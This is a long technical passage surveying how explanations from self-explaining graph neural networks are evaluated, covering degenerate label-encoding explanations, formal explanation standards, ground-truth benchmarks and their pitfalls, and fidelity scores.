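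Because there are 40 blue nodes, an explanation must mark at least 40 red nodes to guarantee a negative label no matter which other nodes are deleted. The penalty for marking them is 40 times the penalty for marking the green node. Under GSAT's formula, marking all 60 red nodes would give a higher loss than assigning both labels a probability of 0.5 on every graph, which has a loss of only 0.69.

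Marking one red node adds as much to the loss as marking the green one. A model could therefore mark one red node in negative graphs and one blue node in positive graphs, and its loss would also be optimal. Those explanations look more sensible, but they are still a code for the label, because a single red node doesn't show how many blue nodes the graph has.

The ban on empty explanations matters for GSAT because unselected nodes still reach the classifier, with a weight of 0.3. If every node had a score of 0.3, the penalty would be zero, and the classifier could count the colours itself. So the proof shows only that the code is optimal among models that select something. A model that selects nothing and whose classifier counts the colours might have a lower loss.

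LRI has the same loss as GSAT, and GMT-lin differs from GSAT only in the number of layers in which the scores weight the messages, so the proof carries over. CAL needs a separate argument because it has no size penalty. Its loss is

L_clf(R) + λ₁ × KL(uniform, g_C(C)) + λ₂ × L_int(R, C′)

where R is the explanation and C the complement. L_clf(R) is the loss for predicting the label from the explanation. The KL term is low when a separate classifier, g_C, gives every label the same probability on the complement. L_int is the loss for predicting the label after adding the representation of another graph's complement, C′, to that of the explanation. The intention is to push everything relevant into R. But g_C can meet its target by ignoring its input and always answering 50:50, and the network can represent every complement as a row of zeros. The red and blue nodes then stay in the complement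 without affecting the loss, and the colour code brings all three terms to zero.

DIR falls outside the theorem because it keeps a fixed share K of each graph, so its explanations cannot shrink to reduce a size penalty. But K can be set too low. If K is 1%, DIR keeps only about one node of a 102-node graph, and no single node can show which colour is in the majority. A model with that setting can be accurate only by using a code. Azzolin and colleagues found DIR using one after ordinary training.

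### Larger codes and swapped colours

Few real data sets have a node that appears in every graph for each class. Theorem 2 therefore replaces single nodes with subgraphs, none of which has to occur in every graph. Azzolin and colleagues divide a collection of subgraphs into separate groups, one per label, so that every graph contains at least one subgraph from its own label's group. The extractor selects the smallest such subgraph, and the classifier predicts the label of the group it belongs to. If no subgraph in a group is larger than the ground-truth explanation for that label, the loss of this code is no higher than that of a model that marks the ground truth.

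In BA-2Motifs, for example, marking the five-node house or ring adds 5 × 1.20 = 6.02 to GSAT's loss with r = 0.3 (before weighting by λ). A code that marks one node for "house" and two joined nodes for "ring" would add only 1.20 and 2.41. Every graph contains single nodes and joined pairs, so finding one gives no information about the label. CAL has no size penalty, so its loss is the same for the code and the ground truth.

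The proof uses only the size of the ground truth, so it works for any other explanation of the same size, whether that explanation is the true cause of the label, a spurious pattern the model picked up, or the part an expert would choose.

The code's assignment of anchor nodes to classes is also arbitrary. The extractor for RBGV could select violet for negative graphs and green for positive ones, and with a matching classifier the loss would be the same. Azzolin and colleagues use green for the negative class in their theoretical example and for the positive class in their experiments. Two models that both predict perfectly can thus give the same explanation for opposite labels. With ten classes, as in handwritten digits, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten anchor nodes to the classes.

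Looking for unstable explanations exposes only some codes. In one of Azzolin and colleagues' examples, the extractor marks either a star or a triangle in positive graphs, whichever is smaller. Adding an edge between two tips of a star creates a triangle, so the explanation changes while the prediction stays the same, and an auditor would notice. In RBGV, the explanation changes only when the majority colour does, so the same check would not detect the code.

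### What the theorems do not establish

Both theorems show that a degenerate solution can have the lowest loss, but not that training will find it. Other solutions may have an equally low loss, as the single red node does, and training may settle on any of these or on one with a higher loss. Azzolin and colleagues found both degenerate and sensible explanations after ordinary training. The theorems do imply that training the same models for longer or on more data would not remove the problem, because further training cannot improve the loss of a model that is already at the optimum.

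Assuming extreme scores is a mild idealisation, because many models deliberately push scores towards the extremes. SMGNN uses an entropy term to do this, and DIR uses a top-K rule. The theorems also assume that the extractor can compute the label and single out the right nodes. This may be hard in a graph with many similar nodes, because message passing can make their representations almost identical.

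The argument also applies to labelling individual nodes. If the task were to label each node by whether it has more red or blue neighbours, an extractor could still encode each label using green and violet nodes.

### Three formal standards for an explanation

We need a definition of a good explanation to say precisely what is wrong with the green node. Azzolin and colleagues compare three kinds of explanation, which are easiest to see with the RBGV rule ("positive if there are more blue nodes than red").

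- A prime implicant explanation guarantees the prediction. Every subgraph of the input that contains the explanation gets the same label, and no smaller part of the explanation has this property. For 60 red and 40 blue nodes, any 40 of the red nodes qualify.
- A minimal explanation is a smallest subgraph that gets the same label when it is the only input. The green node qualifies here, because it contains no red and no blue nodes, and a tie is negative.
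- A non-label-preserving explanation gets a different label when it is the only input. If the graph had 60 blue and 40 red nodes, the code would select violet. The violet node alone is also a tie, so the rule labels it negative although the whole graph is positive.

Only the prime implicant excludes both halves of the colour code. The paper's own test, EST, looks for violations of the prime implicant's guarantee, and with unlimited computing time it would reject the other two kinds of explanation.

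A year earlier, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* had proved that the loss of popular self-explaining models is lowest exactly when every explanation is minimal (the paper calls such explanations "trivial"). The proof assumed a hard extractor, perfect accuracy and a classifier that applies the true rule to any input, including fragments. Such a classifier could never classify violet as "positive". Theorem 1 drops the assumption about the classifier, which allows explanations that are worse than minimal.

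Even a minimal explanation can get a faithfulness score of zero. Suppose a model labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge. For 4-nitroaniline, which has 16 bonds, any single bond is a minimal explanation. Removing that bond leaves 15 others, so the label doesn't change and the explanation's necessity is zero. The paper's faithfulness score is then zero too. This is partly an artefact of the score, since the bond is perfectly sufficient for the label and is also a prime implicant.

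A more worrying example compares that rule with a stricter one, under which a graph is positive only if no node is isolated. When both rules label a graph positive, each edge by itself is a minimal explanation under either rule, and when both label it negative, each node by itself is one. A user who saw only minimal explanations could never tell which rule a model follows. Prime implicants can show which one it follows, because guaranteeing that no node is isolated takes enough edges to touch every node.

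The problem disappears for tasks where the label is positive whenever the graph contains some pattern, such as a nitro group. In these tasks, a minimal explanation of a positive prediction is also a prime implicant. Many benchmarks are of this type, which may be why self-explaining GNNs look better on them than they would on tasks that involve counting. The result still assumes that the classifier applies the true rule, so it doesn't rule out codes.

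Prime implicants are hard to check in practice and can be too large to read. Confirming that 40 red nodes guarantee the label in the 102-node graph would require considering every combination of the other 62 nodes. There are about 4.6 × 10^18 of these, not counting the ways to remove edges. Few users would learn much from a picture with 40 highlighted nodes, when the same explanation can be written as "there are more red nodes than blue".

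### Averaged graphs and counterfactual fidelity

An explanation can also fail because the classifier handles the scores badly. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, studied models such as GSAT in which the score α_e of an edge is the probability of keeping it. The prediction should then be the average over all the subgraphs that could result:

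F(α) = Σ_R g(R) × Π_{e in R} α_e × Π_{e not in R} (1 − α_e)

This is the multilinear extension of g. The sum has 2^m terms for a graph with m edges, so models take the same shortcut as GNNExplainer and run the classifier only once, on the averaged graph.

Chen and colleagues proved that the shortcut gives the wrong answer even for a GNN with no nonlinear functions, as long as it has more than one layer. Suppose one edge joins nodes a and b, and the model keeps it with probability 0.5. Over two layers, some of a's signal travels to b and back, so it is multiplied by the edge's weight twice. In random subgraphs the weight is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its square averages 0.5. In the averaged graph the weight is 0.5, so its square is 0.25. The classifier therefore trains on a distorted signal, which also makes the extractor's scores worse because the extractor learns from the classifier's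 errors.

They introduced counterfactual fidelity to measure the damage. A model has counterfactual fidelity of degree ε if its predictions for two graphs differ by at least ε × δ whenever the true label probabilities differ by at least δ. They then proved that a model has high counterfactual fidelity if it approximates the average well. If each prediction is within η of the truth, then predictions for two graphs whose true probabilities differ by at least δ must differ by at least δ − 2η, so the degree is at least 1 − 2η/δ.

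Checking all pairs of graphs is impossible, so Chen and colleagues perturb the scores instead. They replace a graph's raw scores with random ones that have the same mean and spread, pass them to the classifier, and measure how far the prediction moves, averaged over repeated draws. On BA-2Motifs and a set of mutagenic molecules, GSAT's value was between a third and a half of the value for a model that averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. GSAT's predictions therefore depended relatively little on which edges had the high scores, which is a bad sign if those edges are meant to explain the predictions.

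A high counterfactual fidelity value is much weaker evidence. The colour code for RBGV satisfies the formal definition perfectly, because any model that is always right and fully confident does. It would probably do well on the practical version too, since its classifier responds only to the scores of the green and violet nodes. Counterfactual fidelity measures how strongly the classifier depends on the explanation. In a degenerate model, the classifier depends on it entirely, but the extractor goes unexplained.

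Chen and colleagues proposed two corrected models. GMT-lin applies the scores in only one layer. GMT-sam averages the predictions for many sampled subgraphs, then freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier on its output. They tested both on Spurious-Motif, a synthetic data set in which an irrelevant part of the graph correlates with the label during training. At the lowest of three levels of correlation, GMT-sam's explanations had an AUC of 85.5% against the ground truth, compared with 74.5% for GSAT's, and its predictions were 60.1% accurate, compared with 47.5%. Retraining GSAT's classifier in the same way left its accuracy at 46.5%, so the gain in accuracy seems to come from better explanations.

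Even so, these results measure agreement with a planted pattern, and neither model has a safeguard against codes. GMT-lin is one of the five models in Theorem 1, and a new classifier trained on GMT-sam's frozen extractor could learn the code just as the original one did.

### The same problem in text models

Language researchers found this failure first. Selective rationalization has the same structure as a self-explaining GNN, except that the input is text. One network selects words, and another predicts the label from those words alone. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) described this as a cooperative game and noted that nothing controls the information left outside the selection. Because both networks are trained to make the prediction correct, they can learn to use any selection that signals the label. For example, the first could select a full stop from every good review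 and a comma from every bad one, and the second could predict the label from the punctuation mark.

The paper's remedy had two parts. The selecting network predicts the label explicitly and uses that prediction when choosing words, and an adversary tries to predict the label from the words left over. The model kept its accuracy, and the selections became more comprehensive. But a selector that has already predicted the label can encode it in its choice of words, so the adversary has to prevent this.

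Later work tried to detect a code by giving the explanation to an independent classifier. According to Azzolin and colleagues, Jethani and colleagues (2021) were among the first to show that such architectures can encode predictions in their explanations. The 2021 method trains a separate classifier on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. Because this classifier was not trained with the model being checked, it should be unsure about the label when given only a full stop, which exposes the code. Other researchers then found that degenerate explanations could still get past this method. Puli and colleagues (2024) extended it by adding a second model, which estimates how much the choice of positions alone reveals about the label.

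Azzolin and colleagues doubt that this transfers to graphs, because removing nodes at random can change the true label. If each node in an RBGV graph with 51 red and 49 blue nodes is removed with a probability of one half, the remaining nodes have a blue majority 38% of the time, but the judge would still train on the label "negative". A judge that outputs probabilities can tolerate some such noise. The harder problem may be that a graph with half its nodes removed may look just like a smaller intact graph, whereas a blacked-out pixel is visibly missing.

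### Predictors trained on the complement

The adversary from text models is the most direct defence, and RBGV shows how it should work. If the extractor selects only the green node, the complement still holds 60 red and 40 blue nodes, and the adversary can count them. It could even read the code in reverse, since the green node would be missing from the complement. The extractor therefore has to remove whatever gives the label away. (CAL lacks this pressure because its complement classifier trains to be uninformative, whereas an adversary trains to be right.)

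The result may still not be a full explanation. To defeat the adversary, the extractor needs to take out only the 20 surplus red nodes, which leaves 40 of each colour. Those 20 nodes point to the right colour but don't guarantee the label, because a graph of only those 20 and the 40 blue nodes would be positive.

There is little evidence on how well this mitigation works for GNNs. Azzolin and colleagues treat DIR as having a similar mitigation, but it still produced degenerate explanations when they allowed it only a small share of the graph. This is a hard test, because a tiny explanation cannot contain everything relevant, whatever the training method. They also warn that an extractor trained to leave nothing useful out of the explanation may include spurious or redundant parts, so a defence against codes can bring back the surplus carbons.

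Another proposal, from research on text models, is for the extractor and the classifier to share one encoder. GSAT already does this, and Theorem 1 still applies to it.

### Giving the model a second channel

One reason a model may learn a colour code is that a small subgraph is a poor way to express a count. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proposed Dual-Channel GNNs, which pair the subgraph with a simple rule. One channel is an ordinary self-explaining GNN. The other adds up the features of all the nodes and applies a sparse linear model, whose weights a person can read. A small network then combines the two outputs and shows which channel mattered.

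In RBGV, the summed features include the two colour counts. For a graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes, a linear channel with a weight of −1 for red and 1 for blue computes 40 − 60 = −20 and predicts "negative" with near certainty. This prediction needs no signal through a green node, and the explanation is the rule itself.

The paper tested this on a similar task with only red and blue nodes. Two Dual-Channel models, built on GSAT and SMGNN, both reached 100% accuracy and relied on the linear channel. Switching that channel off cut their accuracy to 50%, while switching off the GNN channel made almost no difference. On a task that required both a cycle and at least two red nodes, the models used both channels, and switching off either one cut their accuracy to between 50% and 60%. When the test graphs differed from the training graphs, the results were mixed. SMGNN improved from 85% to 100%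 on one version of the colour task but fell from 62% to 43% on one version of a motif task.

These tests show that the reported importance of each channel is fairly reliable, which is more than most self-explaining GNNs offer. They do not show that the GNN channel is free of codes. The models relied on that channel for Mutagenicity and the handwritten digits, and it still consists of the same kind of extractor and classifier as before. The second channel removes a reason to use a code only on tasks that a simple rule can solve.

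### Doing without an extractor

The model in *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) predicts from the whole graph instead of using a separate extractor and classifier. It is built so that its output splits exactly into contributions from each feature of each node. Without an extractor, it has no hidden stage that could pass a signal to a classifier.

The construction replaces the usual layers with B-cos transforms. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, the output is

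‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|^B × sign(cos(x, w))

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and cos(x, w) measures how well its direction matches that of w. An ordinary linear layer corresponds to B = 1. Larger values of B suppress the output unless the input and the weights are well aligned. With B = 2, x = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the length is 5, the cosine is 0.6, and the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8.

Multiplying x by the adjusted weights 0.6 × w = (0.6, 0) gives the same result. The features then contribute 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0 × 4 = 0, which add up to the output. Groß and colleagues proved that this still works after many layers of message passing if nodes combine their neighbours' messages by adding them. One forward and one backward pass give all the contributions.

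Groß and colleagues compared the nodes that contributed most with known answers, using the Jaccard index (the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union). The B-cos model scored 0.84 on BA-2Motifs, 0.91 on handwritten digits and 0.96 on a new set of molecules in which the label depends on the type and position of two halogen atoms. GSAT scored 0.57, 0.61 and 0.48, but they could not reproduce its published performance on every data set, so the gap may partly reflect their setup. On two chemical data sets, the B-cos model predicted less accurately than an ordinary GNN, with F1 scores of 0.72 against 0.80 and 0.73 against 0.79.

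They also acknowledge that these comparisons measure plausibility. For faithfulness they rely on the exact decomposition, but it can miss a feature's effect on the output. In the example above, the second feature contributes zero, yet lowering it from 4 to 0 would align the input perfectly with the weights and raise the output from 1.8 to 3. The decomposition doesn't show this large effect because the feature acts by changing the adjusted weights. In the same way, a B-cos GNN could give a node a contribution of zero even though the prediction depends on it.

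## Experiments where the right explanation is known in advance

Groß and colleagues scored B-cos GNNs against known answers, which is one of the oldest tests of GNN explanations. Ying and colleagues introduced it in 2019 together with GNNExplainer. They generated random graphs, planted copies of a small motif in them and based the labels on the motif, so a good explanation had to mark the motif. PGExplainer, SubgraphX and other explainers were later tested in the same way or with a close variant.

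The standard procedure, which Tortorella (2025) describes, needs a data set in which a known motif determines the label. Researchers train a GNN on that data, run an explainer on the trained GNN, and measure how well the parts of the graph that the explainer marks match the motif. This is easy to do and yields a clear number, but it assumes that a GNN that predicts the labels well learned to do so from the motif.

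### Scoring an explanation

Half of the graphs in BA-2Motifs contain a house, a square with a triangle on top, which has six edges. If the base graph of 20 nodes has 19 edges and one more edge connects it to the house, the whole graph has 26 edges. The explainer gives each edge a relevance score.

AUC compares each house edge with each edge outside the house, which makes 6 × 20 = 120 pairs here, and is the share of pairs in which the house edge scores higher. F1 and the Jaccard index apply to the selected subgraph. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected edges that belong to the house) and recall (the share of the house's edges that the explainer selected).

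| Edges in order of score | Selection | AUC | F1 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 house edges, 20 others | top six | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 others, 6 house edges, 17 others | top six | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 6 others, 6 house edges, 14 others | top six | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 house edges, 20 others, all scoring above 0.5 | threshold of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

In the third row the AUC is well above chance, yet the user sees no part of the house. This gets worse in larger graphs. If the graph had 500 edges outside the house and the same six wrong ones at the top, the AUC would be 494/500, or 0.99, and the selected subgraph would still miss the house completely. The AUC is high because the explainer ranks hundreds of irrelevant edges low, which is easy. In the last row the AUC is perfect, but the threshold selects the whole graph. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so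 it is weak evidence about the subgraph the user sees.

### Five pitfalls

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) pointed out that a network may not use the rule that determined the labels in its training data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts the pitfalls that paper described.

One is a default prediction. A model with two labels can look for evidence of one and predict the other whenever it finds none. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus, Faber and colleagues (2022) found a model doing this on BA-2Motifs. In their GNN, every node is in one of a few states, and small decision trees determine how the states change, so a person can read the whole rule. The model was 100% accurate. It predicted "house" if at least five nodes ended up in a particular state, and "ring" otherwise. It had never learned to recognize rings,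 and the importance scores they computed from the trees highlighted only one of the ring's five nodes.

A faithful explainer would score badly on this model. It should mark the house in half of the graphs and no particular edges in the other half, the ring graphs. If it gives every edge of a ring graph the same score, its AUC on those graphs is 0.5 and its average over both classes is 0.75. An explainer that always marks the planted shape has an AUC of 1.00, although half of its explanations are false.

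Redundant evidence causes a similar problem, because a model may need only part of the motif. Ying and colleagues' Tree-Cycles benchmark attaches rings of six nodes to a binary tree, and the task is to predict whether each node belongs to a ring. Apart from the root of the tree, only ring nodes have exactly two neighbours, so Müller and colleagues' model only checks whether a node's neighbours have two neighbours each. It classifies nodes after two layers, before any node has received information from the far side of its ring. The right explanation for a ring node is the two nodes two steps away. Against a ground truth of all six nodes, that explanation has a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.33, so its F1 is 0.50.

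Ying and colleagues' Tree-Grid benchmark, which uses three-by-three grids instead of rings, has the same weakness. In an example from Müller and colleagues, the model classified a node in one corner of a grid without information from the opposite corner, so that opposite corner does not belong in the explanation.

An explainer can also score well without learning anything about the model. Faber and colleagues give the examples of marking a node's nearest neighbours and using personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps restarting at the node in question. Neither method runs the GNN. Chaszczewicz reports that *GraphFramEx* (2022) showed simple baselines like these almost always beat purpose-built explainers on the early synthetic data sets. A node in a house is close to the rest of the house, so marking whatever is nearby works well. This result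 undermines the early benchmarks more than any other, since a high score on them is little evidence that an explainer has learned anything about the network.

The last two pitfalls concern the GNN itself. If it predicts poorly because it never learned the right rule, the explainer cannot find that rule in it. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary GNN was 81% accurate on Mutagenicity. There is little reason to expect explanations of the wrong predictions, about one in five, to agree with the chemistry. The architecture can also force a GNN to use nodes outside the motif. For example, a network that averages over all the nodes in a graph includes those of the base graph, which dilute the motif's signal. Because these nodes affect the output, an explainer that marks some of them is not necessarily mistaken.

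### The benchmarks Faber and colleagues proposed

Despite the title of their paper, Faber and colleagues still preferred testing explanations against known answers to removing parts of real graphs and watching how the prediction changes. Removal produces graphs unfamiliar to the model, and it fails when either of two motifs is enough for the prediction. They recommended better synthetic tasks and built three, called Infection, Community and Negative Evidence.

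Müller and colleagues reused two of these. One is Infection, a random directed graph in which each node is healthy or infected, and a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node. The explanation is the path between them. A model can hardly compute a distance of three without following all three edges, which removes most of the redundancy. But the label also depends on there being no shorter path, which a highlighted subgraph cannot show.

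In Negative Evidence, the graph has 10 red, 10 blue and 1,980 white nodes, and the task is to decide whether a white node has more red or more blue neighbours. If it has three red and two blue, the blue ones count against the answer "red" but are still part of the reason for it. Explainers that identify only supporting evidence will miss them. Faber and colleagues used a one-layer GNN, which receives information only from a node's direct neighbours, so it can base its answer on little besides their colours.

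They tested GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer (which fits a probabilistic model to the GNN's responses) and several general-purpose methods, mostly gradient-based. According to Chaszczewicz, the two explainers made for graphs did poorly, the others had mixed results, and no method mastered all three tasks. These results date from 2021 and cover few explainers, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but the pitfalls still matter because later benchmarks used them as a checklist.

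### GraphXAI and its generator

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), by Agarwal and others, is the best-known attempt to avoid the pitfalls. It introduced GraphXAI, a library of data sets and scores, and ShapeGGen, which generates graphs with known explanations.

ShapeGGen starts from many copies of a motif, such as a house shape. It grows a random subgraph around each copy, in which new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones, and then links the subgraphs. The standard version uses 1,200 subgraphs of about 11 nodes each. A node's label depends on whether one or two motifs lie within one step of it. Four of each node's 11 features carry information about the label, and the other seven are noise. The ground truth therefore covers nodes, edges and features.

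GraphXAI selects the top 25% of the nodes, edges or features and computes the Jaccard index between this selection and the ground truth. This fixed share limits the possible score. If the ground truth makes up a tenth of the graph, an explanation that contains all of it scores only 0.10/0.25 = 0.40.

When a graph has several valid explanations, GraphXAI scores an explanation against the one it matches best. For mutagenic molecules, it accepts a carbon ring with either a nitro group or an amine group. In 4-nitroaniline, each of these has nine atoms, counting the amine group's hydrogens. The table compares three explanations, each of which would be faithful to a different model.

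| Atoms the model uses and the explanation marks | Best Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| ring and nitro group | 9/9 = 1.00 |
| ring and both groups | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| nitro group only | 3/9 = 0.33 |

Accepting several answers is fairer than insisting on one, but it does not help if the model's rule is missing from the list.

The tests covered eight explainers. On the synthetic node-labelling tasks, SubgraphX did best on average, and its explanations were about 2.5 times as accurate as those of the other methods. GradCAM, a gradient method, came second in accuracy. No method did well on every property, and some of the failures were severe:

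- For node features, the most faithful explainer was the plain gradient, which beat a random explanation by only 0.001.
- When the motif was a house, the average unfaithfulness was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. With triangles, which are smaller, it was 60% lower.
- On graphs with a strong link between a protected attribute and the labels, most explainers gave similar explanations after the attribute was flipped.

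The last of these is worrying for anyone who wants to audit a model for discrimination, but it isn't conclusive. A link in the data does not prove that the trained GNN used the attribute, and if the GNN did not use it, the explanations should have stayed the same.

ShapeGGen also allows some shortcuts, although its designers meant its ground truth to be robust against the known pitfalls. Four of the features depend on the label, so a GNN can classify many nodes from their features while making little use of the motifs. Because there are only two classes, the GNN can also learn to recognise two motifs and predict "one" by default, as Müller and colleagues' model did with rings.

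### Rankings that do not carry over

Benchmarks are less useful because the explainer that does best on one may not do best on another. On GraphXAI, SubgraphX did best on the synthetic graphs, but gradient methods did better on the three real-world data sets. Longa and colleagues (2022) built more synthetic data sets along the lines Faber and colleagues recommended, and Chaszczewicz reports that the best explainer changed from one to the next. Explainers that worked well on some GNN architectures also failed on others.

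That last result could have two causes. Some explainers may fail on certain architectures. Or the architectures may have learned different rules from the same data, and the explainers may have reported those rules correctly. Scores against a single ground truth are not enough to tell which is true. Either way, a developer cannot pick an explainer from a published ranking and expect it to work on a new model.

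*GraphFramEx* offered a decision tree for choosing an explainer, but on a new data set the best method was not among the tree's recommendations. For its real-world data, the paper used removal scores rather than known answers.

### Known answers in real data

Random graphs with house motifs are very different from the molecules studied in drug discovery. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) introduces a benchmark with real molecules and a range of tasks, each with a known rationale for its labels. It still found limitations in existing GNN explainers, so the earlier failures were not just a product of artificial graphs.

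For real molecules, the rationale is certain if the label follows from the structure by definition, as with "contains a nitro group". It is much less certain if the label comes from a laboratory measurement, because chemists may know only part of the cause.

The explanation assumed to be correct can be wrong, as the original MUTAG data set shows. This set contains only 188 molecules and is distinct from Mutagenicity, although many papers call both MUTAG. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in the original set has a nitro group, so the group cannot distinguish mutagenic molecules from harmless ones, yet several papers treat it as the correct explanation. Their readable model counts atoms that have three neighbours, none of them oxygen, and predicts "mutagenic" if there are at least four. This rule is 89% accurate, but an explainer that highlighted the atoms it counts would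 score badly if nitro groups were used as the ground truth.

The difference is subtler in Reddit discussion threads, where the nodes are users and the task is to recognise question-and-answer threads. Ying and colleagues had identified users with very many connections as the typical sign of such threads. The readable model also finds these users, but then counts how many of their contacts interact with somebody else, and requires at least 25. An explanation that marked only the central users would look right but omit the count that decides the label.

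### What a match or a mismatch proves

If a model provably uses the motif, an explanation that marks something else is wrong. But planting a motif does not guarantee that the model uses it. In BA-2Motifs, a ring has five edges and a house has six, so if the base graphs all have 19 edges, a ring graph has 25 and a house graph has 26, including the edge that attaches the motif. These totals fit the average that Müller and colleagues list, 50.96 with each edge counted in both directions. A GNN could then reach perfect accuracy by counting edges, without recognising either shape. Every edge would matter equally, so an explainer that gave them all the same score would be right, but its AUC against the planted motif would be only 0.5.

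This is a general difficulty. *BAGEL* (2022), itself a benchmark, acknowledges that it is not always clear whether a model used the ground truth. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting the true explanation to asking the trained model what it was thinking. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour even where it departs from the planted rule, and they do not use ground truth at all.

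One kind of mismatch between an explanation and the known answer is informative whatever rule the model learned. Random base graphs carry no information about the label, so an accurate model must use something that involves the motif, and an explanation containing only base edges leaves out something essential. This is true even of a model that counts edges, since the number of edges outside the motif is the same in both classes. Default predictions are an exception, because they rest on what is absent. The same reasoning rules out the green node as an explanation in RBGV, because it is present in every graph. Known answers are therefore quite good for exposing degenerate explanations, provided the researchers know which parts of the graph are uninformative.

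An explanation that matches the expected one is harder to interpret. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tested this with MixMotif, a data set in which a parameter controls how closely the type of base graph is tied to the type of motif. The researchers trained one GNN on data with no such link and another on data with the parameter at 0.7, so that the second could use the base graph as a shortcut. PGExplainer gave similar explanations for both and still mostly marked the motif. It did well on the biased model by the usual score but failed to expose the bias. Nobody measured exactly how much the second GNN relied on the base graph, so some of those explanations may have been partly right. Azzolin and colleagues later removed this doubt with models trained to hide their use of a colour cue behind plausible drawings of digits.

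### Can better controls close the gap?

Defenders of experiments with known answers reasonably reply that researchers can choose tasks that require the whole motif, discard inaccurate models, and check how the remaining models behave. Some of these precautions help more than others.

High accuracy is weak evidence that a model relies on the expected patterns. Müller and colleagues' models were 100% accurate on BA-2Motifs and Tree-Cycles, but neither used the motifs as the benchmarks' designers intended.

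*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* found that, on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of mutagenic molecules, explainers that scored well against the ground truth also tended to score well on the behavioural measures of sufficiency and necessity. This makes it less likely that the ground truth is irrelevant to the models. However, a correlation between the scores of whole explainers shows little about any single explanation. The paper also used the correlation to justify its behavioural scores, taking the ground truth as the standard, so using those scores to justify the ground truth would be circular.

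A more direct check is to evaluate the planted answer as if an explainer had produced it. *GInX-Eval* (2023) includes the ground truth among the methods it compares, along with random scores and an inverted ground truth, in which an edge with weight w gets 1 − w. If the motif scored no better than its inverse on a test of the model's behaviour, there would be no reason to require explainers to find it. A better score would show that the motif contains something useful, but not that the model needs all of it.

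To find out which rule a model uses, researchers need graphs on which the possible rules give different predictions. In Tree-Cycles, attaching a chain of ten nodes to the tree would work better than deleting an edge from a ring, which destroys the ring and also changes how many neighbours two nodes have. The nodes in the middle of the chain have two neighbours each but belong to no ring, so a model that recognises rings should not classify them as ring nodes, whereas Müller and colleagues' model would. The result would be less clear for an ordinary GNN, because no graph in its training data contained such a chain.

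Readable models avoid this uncertainty because the explainer's output can be checked against the actual rule, but they don't suit every task. On Mutagenicity, Müller and colleagues' model, which replaces the neural networks with decision trees, was 75% accurate, compared with 81% for the ordinary GNN. They also struggled to fit trees to data with many node features, such as Cora. An explainer that passes on a small, readable model may still fail on a large network that combines its inputs in less orderly ways.

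## Experiments that remove or replace parts of the graph

Most GNNs are too complicated to read, and most real data come without known answers. Researchers can still change the graph, run the model again and compare the predictions. Azzolin and colleagues group the scores based on this method by how they change the graph. Some delete the whole explanation or the whole complement, some delete random edges, and some swap the complement for that of another graph.

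### Fid− and Fid+

Let p(G) be the probability that a model gives to a particular label for the graph G, and let R be the explanation. The two most common scores are

Fid− = p(G) − p(R)

Fid+ = p(G) − p(G without R)

and papers usually report their averages over many graphs. Fid− measures sufficiency. A low value is good, because it means that the model still predicts the label when it receives only the explanation. Fid+ measures necessity, and a high value is good.

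Suppose a model gives 4-nitroaniline a probability of 0.95 of being mutagenic. The table compares two explanations, using invented probabilities.

| Explanation | Probability with only the explanation | Probability without the explanation | Fid− | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nitro group | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| amine group | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The nitro group does better on both scores. Some papers combine the scores by subtracting Fid− from Fid+, which gives 0.50 for the nitro group and −0.33 for the amine group. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. It is 0.74 for the nitro group and 0.04 for the amine group.

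Other versions compare labels instead of probabilities. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines the probability of sufficiency as the percentage of graphs for which the explanation alone gives the same prediction as the whole graph. The probability of necessity is the percentage for which removing the explanation changes the prediction. In the example, both explanations are sufficient by this standard, since 0.80 and 0.60 both mean "mutagenic", but only the nitro group is necessary.

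These percentages match the label-based versions of Fid− and Fid+ if the model is always right. When it makes mistakes, the scores depend on which definition is used. Suppose a model wrongly labels a harmless molecule mutagenic because of one group of atoms, and removing the group corrects the mistake. The group counts as necessary because the prediction changed. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, compare each prediction with the true label, so the score goes from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right) and Fid+ is −1. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* takes the absolute value of this change in its label-based version, so Fid+ is +1.

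The names also have different meanings in different papers. Dai and colleagues describe "Fidelity+" as starting from nothing and adding the highest-scoring parts, which tests sufficiency, and "Fidelity−" as removing the important parts in order, which tests necessity. This is the reverse of the definitions above, so a reader who compares results from two papers needs to check the formulas first.

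### Removing a few edges at a time

Deleting a whole explanation or its complement usually leaves an out-of-distribution graph. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* illustrates the problem this causes with a molecule from the Mutagenicity dataset, comparing the chemically accepted explanation with a deliberately wrong one that differs by ten edge changes.

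| Score | Accepted explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fid+ (high is good) | 0.619 | 0.697 |
| Fid− (low is good) | 0.627 | −0.030 |
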